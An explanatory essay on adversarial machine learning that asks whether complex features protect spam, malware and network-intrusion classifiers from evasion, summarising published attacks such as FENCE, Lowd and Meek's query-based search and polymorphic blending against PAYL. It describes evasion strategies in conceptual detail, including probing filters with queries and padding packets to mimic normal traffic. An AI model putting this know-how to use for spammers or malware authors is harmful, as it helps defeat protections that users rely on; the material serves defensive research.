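# Feature complexity as a defence against adversarial inputs, and the borderline cases it leaves

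## Classifiers, features and attempts to evade them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and antivirus firms use them to separate malicious files from harmless ones. In both cases, someone benefits when the classifier errs. Adversarial machine learning studies errors that people cause deliberately. It centres on the adversarial input (many papers write "adversarial example"), an input built to make a classifier err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, found that a few well-chosen changes of wording would get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping the message readable.

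Those early filters relied on simple features, such as the presence of particular words, each of which counted for or against the message by a fixed amount. An obvious response is to make the features more complex. Feature complexity covers how many features affect the verdict, how much they depend on each other, and how hard it is to build an input with chosen feature values. A spammer can easily delete a word, but changing forty interdependent measurements at once without ruining the message is harder. Researchers have already changed their minds once about how much protection this gives.

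### From a message to a verdict

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is a convenient example because anyone can inspect how it scores messages. It has a long list of rules, each of which tests a message for one property, such as whether the subject line is all in capitals or whether the text contains a particular phrase. According to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page of the project's documentation, the program adds up the scores of the rules that match and classifies the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 points by default.

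Call the message x. A feature is a measured property of an input that the classifier uses. Here each rule supplies one feature, with the value 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it does not. The feature map φ is the procedure that turns the message into its list of feature values, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₙ(x)). A scoring function g then turns the list into a single number. In SpamAssassin g is a weighted sum,

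g(φ(x)) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x),

where wᵢ is the score that belongs to rule i. The last step is a comparison with the threshold t: the filter flags x if g(φ(x)) ≥ t and accepts it otherwise. Suppose an advertisement for cheap watches matches three rules, with scores of 2.6, 1.7 and 1.1. The total is 5.4, and the filter flags it. If the sender rewrites the phrase that triggered the last rule, the total drops to 4.3 and the message goes through.

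Machine-learned classifiers have the same structure, but their parts are harder to interpret. A learning algorithm sets the weights from training data, a collection of correctly labelled examples. The score need not be a sum, so the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others. In a deep neural network, the feature map is also learned, and the features have no names. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) still count these hidden features as a feature map in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

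A filter can flag a legitimate message (a false positive) or let spam through (a false negative), and raising the threshold t reduces the first error but increases the second. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, which charts both error rates for version 3.2.0 of the filter, recommends a setting at which false positives are much rarer than missed spam, since for most people losing a real message is the worse mistake. The SpamAssassin project describes its default of 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider with many customers. At a threshold of 8.0, however, the watch advertisement passes unedited.

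### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input that the classifier should flag so that the classifier accepts it, while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. The last condition matters because a blank email will pass most spam filters but cannot sell anything.

Spammers were evading filters long before researchers developed a theory of evasion. Biggio and Roli describe a series of methods that changed only the mail being sent. Spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words that filters associate with legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the whole message inside an attached image, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then obscured the images with random noise, much as websites distort letters to keep out automated visitors.

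Poisoning, unlike evasion, is an attack on the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by timing in its taxonomy of attacks: a poisoner inserts or alters examples during training, whereas an evader controls only what he submits to a finished model. A spam filter can be open to both. SpamAssassin, for example, can learn automatically from mail it has just scored, so a sender who got it to learn from enough disguised advertising as legitimate mail would change how the filter scores everyone's messages. Feature complexity is a proposed defence against evasion, and keeping the training data clean is a separate problem.

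Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that an adversarial input must be a change too small for a human viewer to notice, an idea spread by research on image recognition. Spam and malware have to keep working, but they don't have to stay close to the original. A sensible attacker also won't stop just below the threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that a defender can block such inputs by adjusting the threshold slightly, so the better strategy is to push the score as far into legitimate territory as the constraints allow. If the mail administrator lowered t to 4.0, the filter would again catch the watch advertisement at 4.3, but not a version that scored 0.5.

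### Problem space and feature space

Spammers and malware authors can edit their messages and files, but they cannot directly change the feature values inside a classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore distinguish the problem space, the set of real inputs, from the feature space, the set of feature lists. The feature map computes a feature list from each input, but it usually cannot be reliably reversed. Many different messages can share one feature list, and some lists match no possible message. For example, if one rule tests for a link and another tests for a link to a blacklisted site, no email can match the second rule without matching the first.

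Images are the easy case for attackers, who can set each pixel more or less independently. Much of the research assumes this freedom, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this often unstated assumption fails in areas such as malware detection, where features can be hard to reverse-engineer.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on anyone who edits real objects. The attacker has only certain transformations available, perhaps adding code but not removing it. The edited object must keep the behaviour that made it worth sending. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. And it must survive routine preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out code that never runs. Meeting these conditions changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. If δ is the change in feature values that the attacker wants, the edited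 input x′ will in general have

φ(x′) = φ(x) + δ + η,

where η stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. To add one function call to an Android app, for instance, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and each addition may register as a feature of its own. Side effects can push the score either way, and when the feature map is complicated the attacker generally cannot compute them in advance. PDF files show a similar pattern: Biggio and colleagues treat removing content as infeasible there, and adding content may alter several features together.

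An evading file can exist only if an evading feature list exists, but an evading feature list can exist without a file to match it. Pierazzi and colleagues prove the first point and explain the second by the side effects of editing a file, which may leave no real edit that produces exactly the feature list the attacker wants. They also prove that an evading feature list does guarantee an evading file if the attacker knows transformations that can set any feature to any permitted value. An experiment that changes only feature lists may thus find "evasions" that are impossible with real files, and make a classifier look weaker than it is. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), a paper on hardening malware detectors, therefore treats attacks on actual programs as the accurate picture of the threat.

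### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker with full access has a copy of the classifier: its features, weights and threshold. Anyone can download SpamAssassin, so a spammer facing a standard installation nearly has this access and can score any number of drafts on a private machine, though local adjustments and whatever the filter has learned from local mail remain unknown. An attacker with access to scores can submit an input and see its score. By default, SpamAssassin adds a header to every message giving the score, the threshold and the names of the tests that matched, and a spammer needs only a mailbox behind the filter to read it. With accept-or-reject answers alone, a spammer learns only whether the message landed in the inbox or the junk folder.

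Full access is usually called "white-box". NIST divides "black-box" attacks into score-based and decision-based ones, and various "gray-box" mixtures lie between white-box and black-box. Even the least access gives an attacker a good deal to work with. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a surrogate model, a private approximation of the target. In the version Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects data similar to the defender's, labels it with the target classifier where possible, trains the surrogate on the result, and prepares the evasion against the surrogate before using it on the target.

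Attackers in "black-box" settings are less often totally ignorant of the classifier than the term suggests. To make any progress, they must know, or find out, roughly what kind of features it uses. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who pads a malicious program with code that never runs. This may work against a detector that examines the file, but it has no effect on one that monitors the program as it runs.

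Attackers also differ in whether they need a particular input to pass, such as a specific piece of ransomware or a specific message to one employee, or would accept any input that passes and does some harm. The same filter can be strong against the first kind of attacker and nearly useless against the second. If each new variant of an advertisement had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, a sender with a single variant would almost certainly fail, while a sender who tried 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

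### The true security level

Questions such as "is this filter secure?" have no answer until someone specifies the attacker. Security researchers call that specification a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues build it from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The true security level of a classifier is how well it holds against the best attack open to the attacker in a stated threat model. For an attacker with full access, unlimited time and one particular input to get through, the definition is easy to write down. Let A(x) be the set of all inputs that the attacker can make from a malicious input x and that still serve the purpose. The true security level is then the share of malicious inputs for which no permitted change helps:

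S = Pr[ g(φ(x′)) ≥ t for every x′ in A(x) ].

An attacker with fewer queries or less computing power will miss some of the evading inputs, so the level against that attacker is at least as high. An attacker who will accept any input that passes needs only one exception.

The level also depends on the size of A(x). Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against the amount of change the attacker may make, because the curves of two classifiers can cross. The classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs may lose accuracy faster as the allowed change grows.

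S is much easier to define than to compute. Carlini and colleagues note that worst-case quantities of this kind can often be computed in principle, by enumerating every permitted change, but that this is usually intractable in practice. A defender therefore has only measured robustness, the result against the attacks that somebody has tried. This can overstate a classifier's robustness, because the best attack may be one that nobody has thought of. Random testing is even less reliable. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an adversary would search for it deliberately.

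Kerckhoffs's principle, published by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to classifiers, this means that the defender should assume the attacker knows the features, the model and the defence, and should rely only on secrets that are easy to replace and that attackers cannot extract through queries. How much other kinds of secrecy help in practice is disputed.

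### Three claims about complex features

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried. They had no rigorous explanation but guessed that the detector's complex nonlinear transformation of the features was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli, who recount this work, say the guess was wrong. The attack could fool a classifier that computes a weighted sum, but it was too simple to fool a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used a better attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

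The episode bears on three claims about complex features, all of which may be true. The first is that complex features make evasion harder, as Šrndić and Laskov supposed. The second is that they leave borderline regions, sets of inputs on which the verdict has only weak support, and that attackers can find these regions. The third is that they prevent both defenders and attackers from knowing how secure a detector is. The 0.025% figure misled the people who built the detector, and an attacker who had tried the same method and failed would have had just as little idea how close a working evasion was.

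## How complex features raise the cost of evasion

Complexity can make an attacker's work harder in three ways. A classifier may spread weight over so many features that a few edits hardly change its score. Its features may depend on one another, so changing one also changes others. Or the feature map may be so hard to reverse that an attacker who knows which feature values he wants still cannot find a file that has them. These properties need not occur together. For example, SpamAssassin adds up the scores of hundreds of rules, but many of them are easy to reverse. Anyone who reads that a rule checks for capitals in the subject line knows how to avoid it.

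Any claim that one classifier costs more to evade than another needs a unit of cost. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use the hardness of evasion, which is the smallest number of features an attacker has to change to get a malicious input accepted, averaged over malicious inputs:

H = average over malicious x of min { c(x′, x) : g(φ(x′)) < t },

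where c(x′, x) counts the features whose values differ between the original and the edited input. If the features are words, H is the number of words a spammer has to add, delete or misspell in a typical message. For other kinds of features, the number of features that change and the number of edits the attacker makes can be far apart.

### Spreading the weight

Suppose a message has ten suspicious traits with a total weight of 14, and the filter flags messages that score 7 or more. If two of the traits weigh 6 and 4 and the other eight weigh 0.5 each, the spammer can remove the two heavy ones, which lowers the score to 4, and the message passes. If all ten weigh 1.4, removing five leaves the score at exactly 7, which is still flagged, so the spammer has to remove a sixth. Spreading the weight evenly triples the number of edits needed, even though the message and its original score are the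 same.

Flatter weights also cause new errors. A spam message with only the two heaviest traits scores 10 under the first set of weights and 2.8 under the second, so the filter now lets it through unedited. A legitimate message with five of the weak traits goes from 2.5 to 7.0 and lands in the junk folder. Learning algorithms give some features large weights because those features separate spam from legitimate mail well, and flattening the weights loses part of that information.

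Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, nevertheless proposed making feature weights somewhat more even. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, explain that the features with the largest weights discriminate best, and that a spammer can guess reasonably well which those are. Globerson and Roweis had already warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, partly because a feature can also disappear without an attack, as when a sensor fails. But they considered spreading weight evenly too generic a remedy, and designed a learning algorithm to withstand an adversary who deletes features. According to Biggio and colleagues, SpamAssassin's developers let a learning algorithm propose the rule scores and then adjust them by hand, because they do not consider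 the learned weights reliable enough.

Averaging, one of the methods Kolcz and Teo proposed, trains several linear classifiers on the same messages, hiding a different random subset of the features from each, and then averages their weights. When the most informative words are hidden, the learning algorithm has to give more weight to less informative features. The averaged weights form a single linear classifier, so the finished filter runs as fast as an ordinary one.

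Weight evenness measures how flat the weights are. Sort them by absolute size, largest first, and let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. For n features,

E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))].

E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. In the ten-trait example, the uneven weights give E ≈ 0.41.

Biggio and colleagues tested whether ensembles, which combine several classifiers into one, flatten the weights in practice and whether this makes evasion harder. They trained on 20,000 emails from 2007 and tested on the next 20,000, using 20,000 words as features. They tried random feature subsets, which are very close to averaging, and bagging, in which each member learns from a random resample of the training messages. Both learning algorithms they used, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), produced weighted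 sums. The table gives the weight evenness E, with the range over ensembles of different sizes and settings.

| Learning algorithm | Single classifier | Bagging | Random feature subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.330–0.346 | 0.258–0.342 |
| SVM | 0.233 | 0.252–0.274 | 0.192–0.251 |

The gains were small, but they came with almost no loss of accuracy on unmodified mail, where most of the ensembles did slightly better than the single classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then simulated a spammer who knows every weight and changes the heaviest words first. Bagging always made both kinds of classifier more robust. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of only five, and never helped the SVM, even when they had spread its weights a little more evenly. Changing fewer than 20 words was enough to cut the detection measure by about a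 fifth for logistic regression, including its ensembles, and with enough changes all the spam got past every classifier.

People often argue that ensembles are harder to evade because an attacker has to fool several classifiers instead of one. Biggio and colleagues found no clear evidence for this in the literature and one result against it. In that result, an impostor who faked only one trait could defeat biometric systems that combine several. In their account, an ensemble of linear classifiers helps because it makes the feature weights more even.

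Zhang and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, later cast doubt on that account. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost zero correlation between how even the weights were and how hard the classifiers were to evade. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it ignores the data. In the ten-trait filter, for example, equal weights put E at its maximum, but a message with only five of the traits scores exactly 7.0, and a single edit gets it through. How much the spammer must change depends on how far the message scores above the threshold, but the formula for E includes neither the message nor the threshold.

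The two findings may be compatible. The ensembles from 2010 were variants of the same well-trained filter, so they differed mainly in evenness, whereas the classifiers trained on 200 emails each probably differed in many other ways too. If so, evenness is a reasonable guide for adjusting a given filter but a poor one for choosing between filters.

The argument for even weights also assumes that the attacker changes a few features completely. Suppose instead that the ten traits come in degrees and he can weaken all of them at once. If he reduces each one by slightly more than half, the total drops from 14 to just under 7 whatever the individual weights are, so spreading the weight does not help the defender. According to *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, a suitable restraint on the weights during training can drastically improve the security of a linear classifier, but the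 right restraint depends on the kind of attack.

### Removing features

If extra features make evasion harder, removing features should make it easier. Designers routinely remove them to save computing time or to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data, a step known as feature selection. Standard methods keep the features that contribute most to accuracy, so redundant features are among the first they remove, even though these give the attacker more to change. If the ten traits nearly always occur together, two of them identify spam about as well as all ten, but a spammer facing the two-trait filter has at most two things to change. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which using feature selection to shrink a filter's dictionary left its accuracy on ordinary mail intact but let spammers get through with fewer changes.

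Evasion is even easier when an attacker can replace a feature the classifier uses with an equivalent one it doesn't. If a spam filter keeps "cheap" and drops "inexpensive" as redundant, a spammer can write "inexpensive" without raising the message's spam score. Similarly, Unix has several commands that display a file and more than one way to copy it, so the author of a malicious script can use whichever one the detector doesn't check. A designer can respond by merging interchangeable words or commands into one feature, with the value 1 if any of them occurs. The classifier then has fewer features than if each synonym had its own, but swapping one synonym for another no longer helps the attacker.

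The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to take security into account when choosing the features. They build up the set one feature at a time. At each step they train a classifier with each remaining candidate added, attack it, and keep the candidate with the highest value of

G + λH,

where G is accuracy on unmodified inputs, H is the hardness of evasion (rescaled to be comparable), and λ sets how much security counts. This takes a lot of computation, since every candidate at every step needs its own simulated attack, but the designer only has to do it once, before the classifier goes into use.

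In a test on spam with a pool of 500 words, feature sets chosen by this method detected unmodified spam about as well as sets of the same size chosen for accuracy alone. Under attack they always did significantly better, both against a spammer who knew the filter and against one who had only a surrogate trained on 500 emails. But a spammer with only the surrogate could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if he knew which words the filter used.

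A second experiment used PDF files, with counts of 114 structural keywords as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The method gave a clear advantage against attackers with a surrogate, at least for the smaller feature sets. Against an attacker with full knowledge, few of the differences were statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from choosing keywords that are more frequent in malicious files, because an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts to the level of a legitimate file. Such keywords are similar to conserved features, which an attacker cannot remove without destroying what makes the input harmful. In both experiments the feature sets compared were the same size, so the gain in security came entirely from which features they contained.

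In image recognition, removing features can even help the defender. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and let the attacker change every pixel by up to half its value. Many of the images' 784 pixels barely vary in ordinary digits, yet a linear classifier may still give them some weight. This is harmless in normal use, because those pixels add roughly the same amount to every score, but an attacker who can alter them has another way to change the score.

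Removing the pixels that barely vary left 298 pixels and helped very little. Keeping only the 17 most informative pixels substantially lowered the error rates under attack, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unmodified digits. Attacks still raised the 17-pixel classifiers' error rate for 3s from 3.4% to 93%.

More features help the defender only if the attacker has to change them and each change takes extra effort. This explains why the results for spam and images differ. A spammer has to change each word separately, so another relevant word in the filter means another edit. An attacker who can adjust every pixel at once needs no extra effort to change one more, and each additional pixel increases his total influence on the score.

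In the experiments on digits that used all 784 pixels, the attacker needed a median of 903 steps to fool a linear classifier, 1,699 to fool an SVM with a nonlinear score and 1,911 to fool a neural network. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the nonlinear scores. With 17 pixels, however, the linear classifier held up best as the attacks grew stronger.

### Features that depend on one another

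A spammer can add or remove one word without changing the others, but an attacker who changes one measurement of network traffic has to change others with it. An average has to lie between the minimum and the maximum, and because a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, a connection cannot carry many bytes in few packets.

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network that uses 89 features computed from a large company's web traffic to judge whether an internet domain is malicious. They first ran a standard attack designed for images, which ignores how features depend on one another. It appeared to succeed with 98% of the malicious domains, but it produced feature values that no real traffic could have. In one case, a single computer had contacted the domain, so the average number of connections per computer had to equal the total, but the attack had set the total to about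 234 and the average to about 60.

The obvious fix is to run the same attack and then correct the inconsistent features. Chernikova and Oprea tried this too, and the attack worked for 2 of 412 domains (about 0.5%). If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the classifier was nearly unbreakable, much as Šrndić and Laskov did for their PDF detector.

Chernikova and Oprea designed the FENCE attack to respect the dependencies from the start. The program first computes how strongly each changeable feature affects the score and selects the one with the greatest effect. If this feature belongs to a family, a group of features that have to change together, the program changes one representative of the family, such as the number of packets sent, and recalculates the others from it. Every intermediate feature list therefore satisfies the dependencies. If the result is too far from the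 original, the program halves the change and tries again. It repeats this process until the classifier accepts a feature list or no permitted moves remain.

FENCE succeeded with 98.3% of the domains under the same limit on total change that had left the repaired attack at 0.5%. A version that picked features at random still reached 91.7%. The dependencies therefore did little to stop an attack that took them into account, although they had stopped one that ignored them. Chernikova and Oprea did not have the raw web traffic for these domains, so they tested these attacks only in feature space.

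The other target was a classifier that detects machines infected by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It used 756 features, which summarised a machine's traffic on each of 17 network ports in a given time window, and the attacker could influence 432 of them. With a moderate limit on the total change, FENCE fooled the classifier in 99% of cases. Above a fairly low limit, every successful attack needed at most 12 additional connections. In one example, the infected machine opens 12 connections on port 443, used for encrypted web traffic, and sends 87 packets over each to an address the attacker controls. The machine can continue its malicious activity as before.

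Here the dependence among features helps the attacker. The features for one port all summarise the same connections, so a single kind of edit changes them all at once. A short script can open a dozen connections, so the attack takes much less work than one would expect from the 432 changeable features.

The richer features did make evasion somewhat harder. Chernikova and Oprea also trained a classifier on the raw data for single connections, where the attacker could change three numbers, and they evaded it every time by adding a few packets and bytes. Summarising the traffic by port raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.70 to 0.97, and the attacker then needed a dozen connections instead of a few packets. Training the domain classifier on examples of their own attack helped much more. The attack's success rate fell to 16.5% with the same 89 features, although other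 attacks might do better.

The scoring function can also make features interdependent, when the effect of one feature varies with the values of others. An attack that always makes the change that lowers the score fastest may then reach a flat region, where the classifier still labels the file malicious but no small change lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues run the attack twice, because a flat region that stops the first run need not affect the second. The first run starts from the malicious input. The second starts from the nearest legitimate input and moves back towards the malicious one for as long as the classifier still accepts the result. They keep whichever evading input is closer to the original malicious input.

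### Feature maps that are hard to reverse

FENCE relies on someone being able to write down how the features depend on each other. With network statistics this is a matter of arithmetic. With programs it is much harder, because an edit has side effects η besides the wanted change δ. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum, the score of the edited file is

g(φ(x′)) = g(φ(x)) + w·δ + w·η,

where w is the list of weights and w·δ means that each change is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Suppose a malicious app scores 9, the threshold is 7, and the attacker wants to add two harmless-looking features worth −1.5 each. On paper this gives a score of 6. If the code he has to import for them triggers three other features worth 0.4 each, the app scores 7.2 and the detector still flags it. He can add more harmless features, but these may have side effects as well.

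Finding a real file that matches a desired feature list is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a practical way to avoid it. The attacker lists manipulations he can perform on real files, such as disguising code with existing tools, and searches only among the files they can produce. He may miss the easiest evasion, but any he finds will be a real file.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector in this way. According to Chernikova and Oprea, the program transplants pieces of working code from harmless apps into the malicious one. The attacker therefore does not have to invent code to match a feature list. Chernikova and Oprea also mention black-box attacks on PDF detectors that search through permitted changes to the file itself, one of them using a process modelled on biological evolution.

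All these attacks run the feature map only forwards. The attacker makes an edit, obtains the score and keeps the edit if the score has improved. A feature map that is hard to reverse therefore forces the attacker to use trial and error instead of calculation, and the protection this gives depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a malware author can make any combination of 30 harmless modifications. There are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, but he doesn't have to try them all. He can test each modification separately, keep the best, test the remaining 29 on top of it, and so on, which takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 trials. This is well within the 1,000 queries that recent black-box attacks typically stay below, according to NIST.

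The shortcut works if each modification has a similar effect whatever else the attacker has changed. If some modifications lower the score only in combination, he can't tell whether he is getting closer by testing them separately, and the number of trials can grow towards the full billion. Proofs that evasion is computationally hard rely on this kind of interaction. An irreversible map gives the most protection when the features also interact strongly and the attacker has few trials. If he has his own copy of the classifier, he may need only computer time to run even a large number of trials.

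### Counting edits and pricing them

The hardness of evasion does not account for some changes being harder to make than others. Misspelling a word takes a second. In one of Chernikova and Oprea's evading feature lists, however, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616 days. To achieve this honestly, the attacker would have to wait nearly nine more years. They acknowledge that this may be prohibitive and note that the attack can be set to leave the feature alone. A filter with one feature this hard to change may be harder to evade than one with hundreds of features that a script can change, provided that the one feature has enough weight to decide the verdict.

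Spammers can also spread the work of editing over many messages. A spammer who finds six edits that get an advertisement past a widely used filter can send a million copies of the result. Making six edits instead of two triples the work on the template but adds almost nothing per copy.

Finally, H is an average over malicious inputs. This suits an attacker who needs a particular input to get through, but it is much less informative about one who will accept any input that passes. With ten equal weights of 1.4, the filter accepts every message that has four traits or fewer. A message with ten traits therefore needs six edits, one with seven needs three, and one with five needs one, for an average of 3.3. A spammer willing to send any of the three needs only one edit. If he writes the advertisement from scratch, he can stop at four traits and needs no edits.

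## How hard finding an evasion is in theory

The hardness of evasion H is the fewest edits that will evade the classifier, but an attacker has to find those edits before making them. If the search took too long to be practical, a classifier would be safe in practice even though evading inputs existed. Encryption protects messages this way, because the right key exists but trying every key would take far too long. Complex features might protect a classifier similarly, and researchers have been proving theorems about this since 2005.

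The theorems distinguish polynomial searches from exponential ones. A search is polynomial if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features n, such as n². It is exponential if each extra feature multiplies the work, as in 2ⁿ. With 100 features, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

### Searching with accept-or-reject answers

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) sets out the problem that later work builds on. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any list of features, but he learns only whether the classifier flags it. He starts with one flagged input and one accepted input. A cost a(x) measures how far an input x is from the one he would ideally send, and the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest a(x) among inputs the classifier accepts. If a(x) counts changed features, H is the MAC averaged over malicious inputs.

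Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE k-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if an attacker can always use polynomially many queries to find an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

Linear classifiers with continuous features fail this test of security almost completely. The attacker takes the flagged input and changes its features one by one to their values in the accepted input. At some point the verdict flips, so the feature he has just changed must carry weight. He adjusts that feature until the input is at the threshold, then varies each of the others until the verdict flips again, which reveals their relative weights. If the costs of separate changes add up, he can get as close to the MAC as he likes by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

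Features with only two values, such as whether a word is present, are harder to probe because an attacker can't change them by small amounts. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

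The attacker doesn't need to settle that question, however. He starts from the accepted input and undoes its differences from his ideal message one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the classifier still accepts the result. Then he tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. When neither step works any more, he has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided he minds every change equally. If an accepted input with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more to get the message accepted than his two least useful changes together, so he could still replace those two with it.

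Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list. With a list of 1,000 common English words, he typically changed 34 words to evade a naive Bayes filter and 12 to evade a maximum entropy filter, after about 25,000 and 10,000 queries respectively. Across all the word lists, more than half of his evasions changed at most 17% more words than the optimum, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which he never found a word that changed the classification, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter had more large weights, which fits the argument for spreading weight across features.

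Ten thousand test emails is still a lot, and with a list of 23,000 words the median for naive Bayes rose to 261,000. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected knowledge of spam to reduce the number of test emails considerably.

They also describe a classifier that defeats the search. Suppose it accepts exactly two feature lists, and the attacker knows one but would prefer the other. The other could be any of the remaining 2ⁿ − 1 lists, and he can't learn from a query how close his guess is. A spam filter like this would be useless, since it would reject nearly all legitimate mail. A useful filter has to accept a large and varied set of messages, which gives the attacker much more information to work with.

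### Classifiers with one convex class

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A linear classifier divides feature space into two convex sets. Some anomaly detectors, which flag whatever looks unusual, accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour, so only their accepted set is convex. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to all classifiers with at least one convex class. Mapping the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries, but an evasion requires only one good point beyond it.

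Suppose a classifier's flagged set is convex and costs add up across features. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the 2n inputs that reach it by raising or lowering a single feature. If the classifier flags all of them, it must also flag every input that costs C or less, because those inputs lie between the tested ones. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. Either result narrows the range in which the MAC can lie, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C inside that range.

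If C⁺ is a cost known to be too low and C⁻ the cost of a known evasion, he comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the MAC after

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

rounds. With 1,000 features, a starting ratio of 1,024 and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7, so he needs at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a variant in which the number of queries grows with √L instead of L. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than n queries.

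When the accepted set is the convex one, those 2n tests can miss it. Nelson and colleagues use random sampling instead, and the number of queries grows roughly as n⁵. For 1,000 features, n⁵ is 10¹⁵, which is more queries than any mail server would answer. A polynomial bound therefore doesn't show that an attack is practical.

The difficulty also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If the flagged set is convex and cost is the straight-line distance from the original input, getting close to the MAC can take exponentially many queries. The single-feature tests still let him find a rough answer. If the classifier flags all 2n test inputs at distance C, it must flag everything within C/√n, so by narrowing the range as before he can find an evasion at most about √n times as far from the original as the closest one. With 100 features, that is a factor of ten, which may or may not be close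 enough for his purposes.

All these results assume that the attacker can submit any feature list he likes. Side effects and irreversible feature maps often prevent this. Many classifiers with complex features also have no convex class, in which case the attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but he still might.

### Blending into network traffic

Intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for attacks, give the fullest example of defenders adding complexity and attackers responding. PAYL, developed at Columbia University, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length. To score a new packet, it takes the difference between the observed and normal frequency of each byte value, divides by the usual variation, and adds up the results. It flags the packet if the score exceeds a threshold.

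PAYL worked well against polymorphic attacks, which encrypt their code differently in every copy so that no fixed signature matches them. The encrypted copies still differ from normal web traffic, which is mostly printable text. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues made the encrypted code look normal too. Their attacker watches ordinary traffic to the target and estimates PAYL's profile from it. He then replaces each byte of the attack code with one common in that traffic, includes a table for reversing the replacement, and pads the rest of the packet to correct the remaining differences in byte frequency.

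The amount of padding depends on the most overused byte. If f(b) is the share of byte b in normal traffic and f̂(b) its share in the disguised code, an exact match requires a packet δ times as long as the code, where

δ = max over b of f̂(b)/f(b).

If one byte makes up 6% of the disguised code but only 2% of normal traffic, the packet has to be three times as long as the disguised code. A good replacement table keeps δ small.

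Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, more than four million packets. Their attacker needed between 8 and 14 packets to learn a usable profile. They also tested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes, which captures some of the order in a packet and gives the detector up to 65,536 features instead of 256. Against this version, the attacker needed 18 to 40 packets to learn one. The table shows how many packets the attacker had to spread the attack over to avoid detection when PAYL's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of normal packets. It gives results for the better of two ways of making the replacements.

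| Packet length in bytes | PAYL with single bytes | PAYL with byte pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 418 | 12 | 8 |
| 730 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,460 | 3 | 2 |

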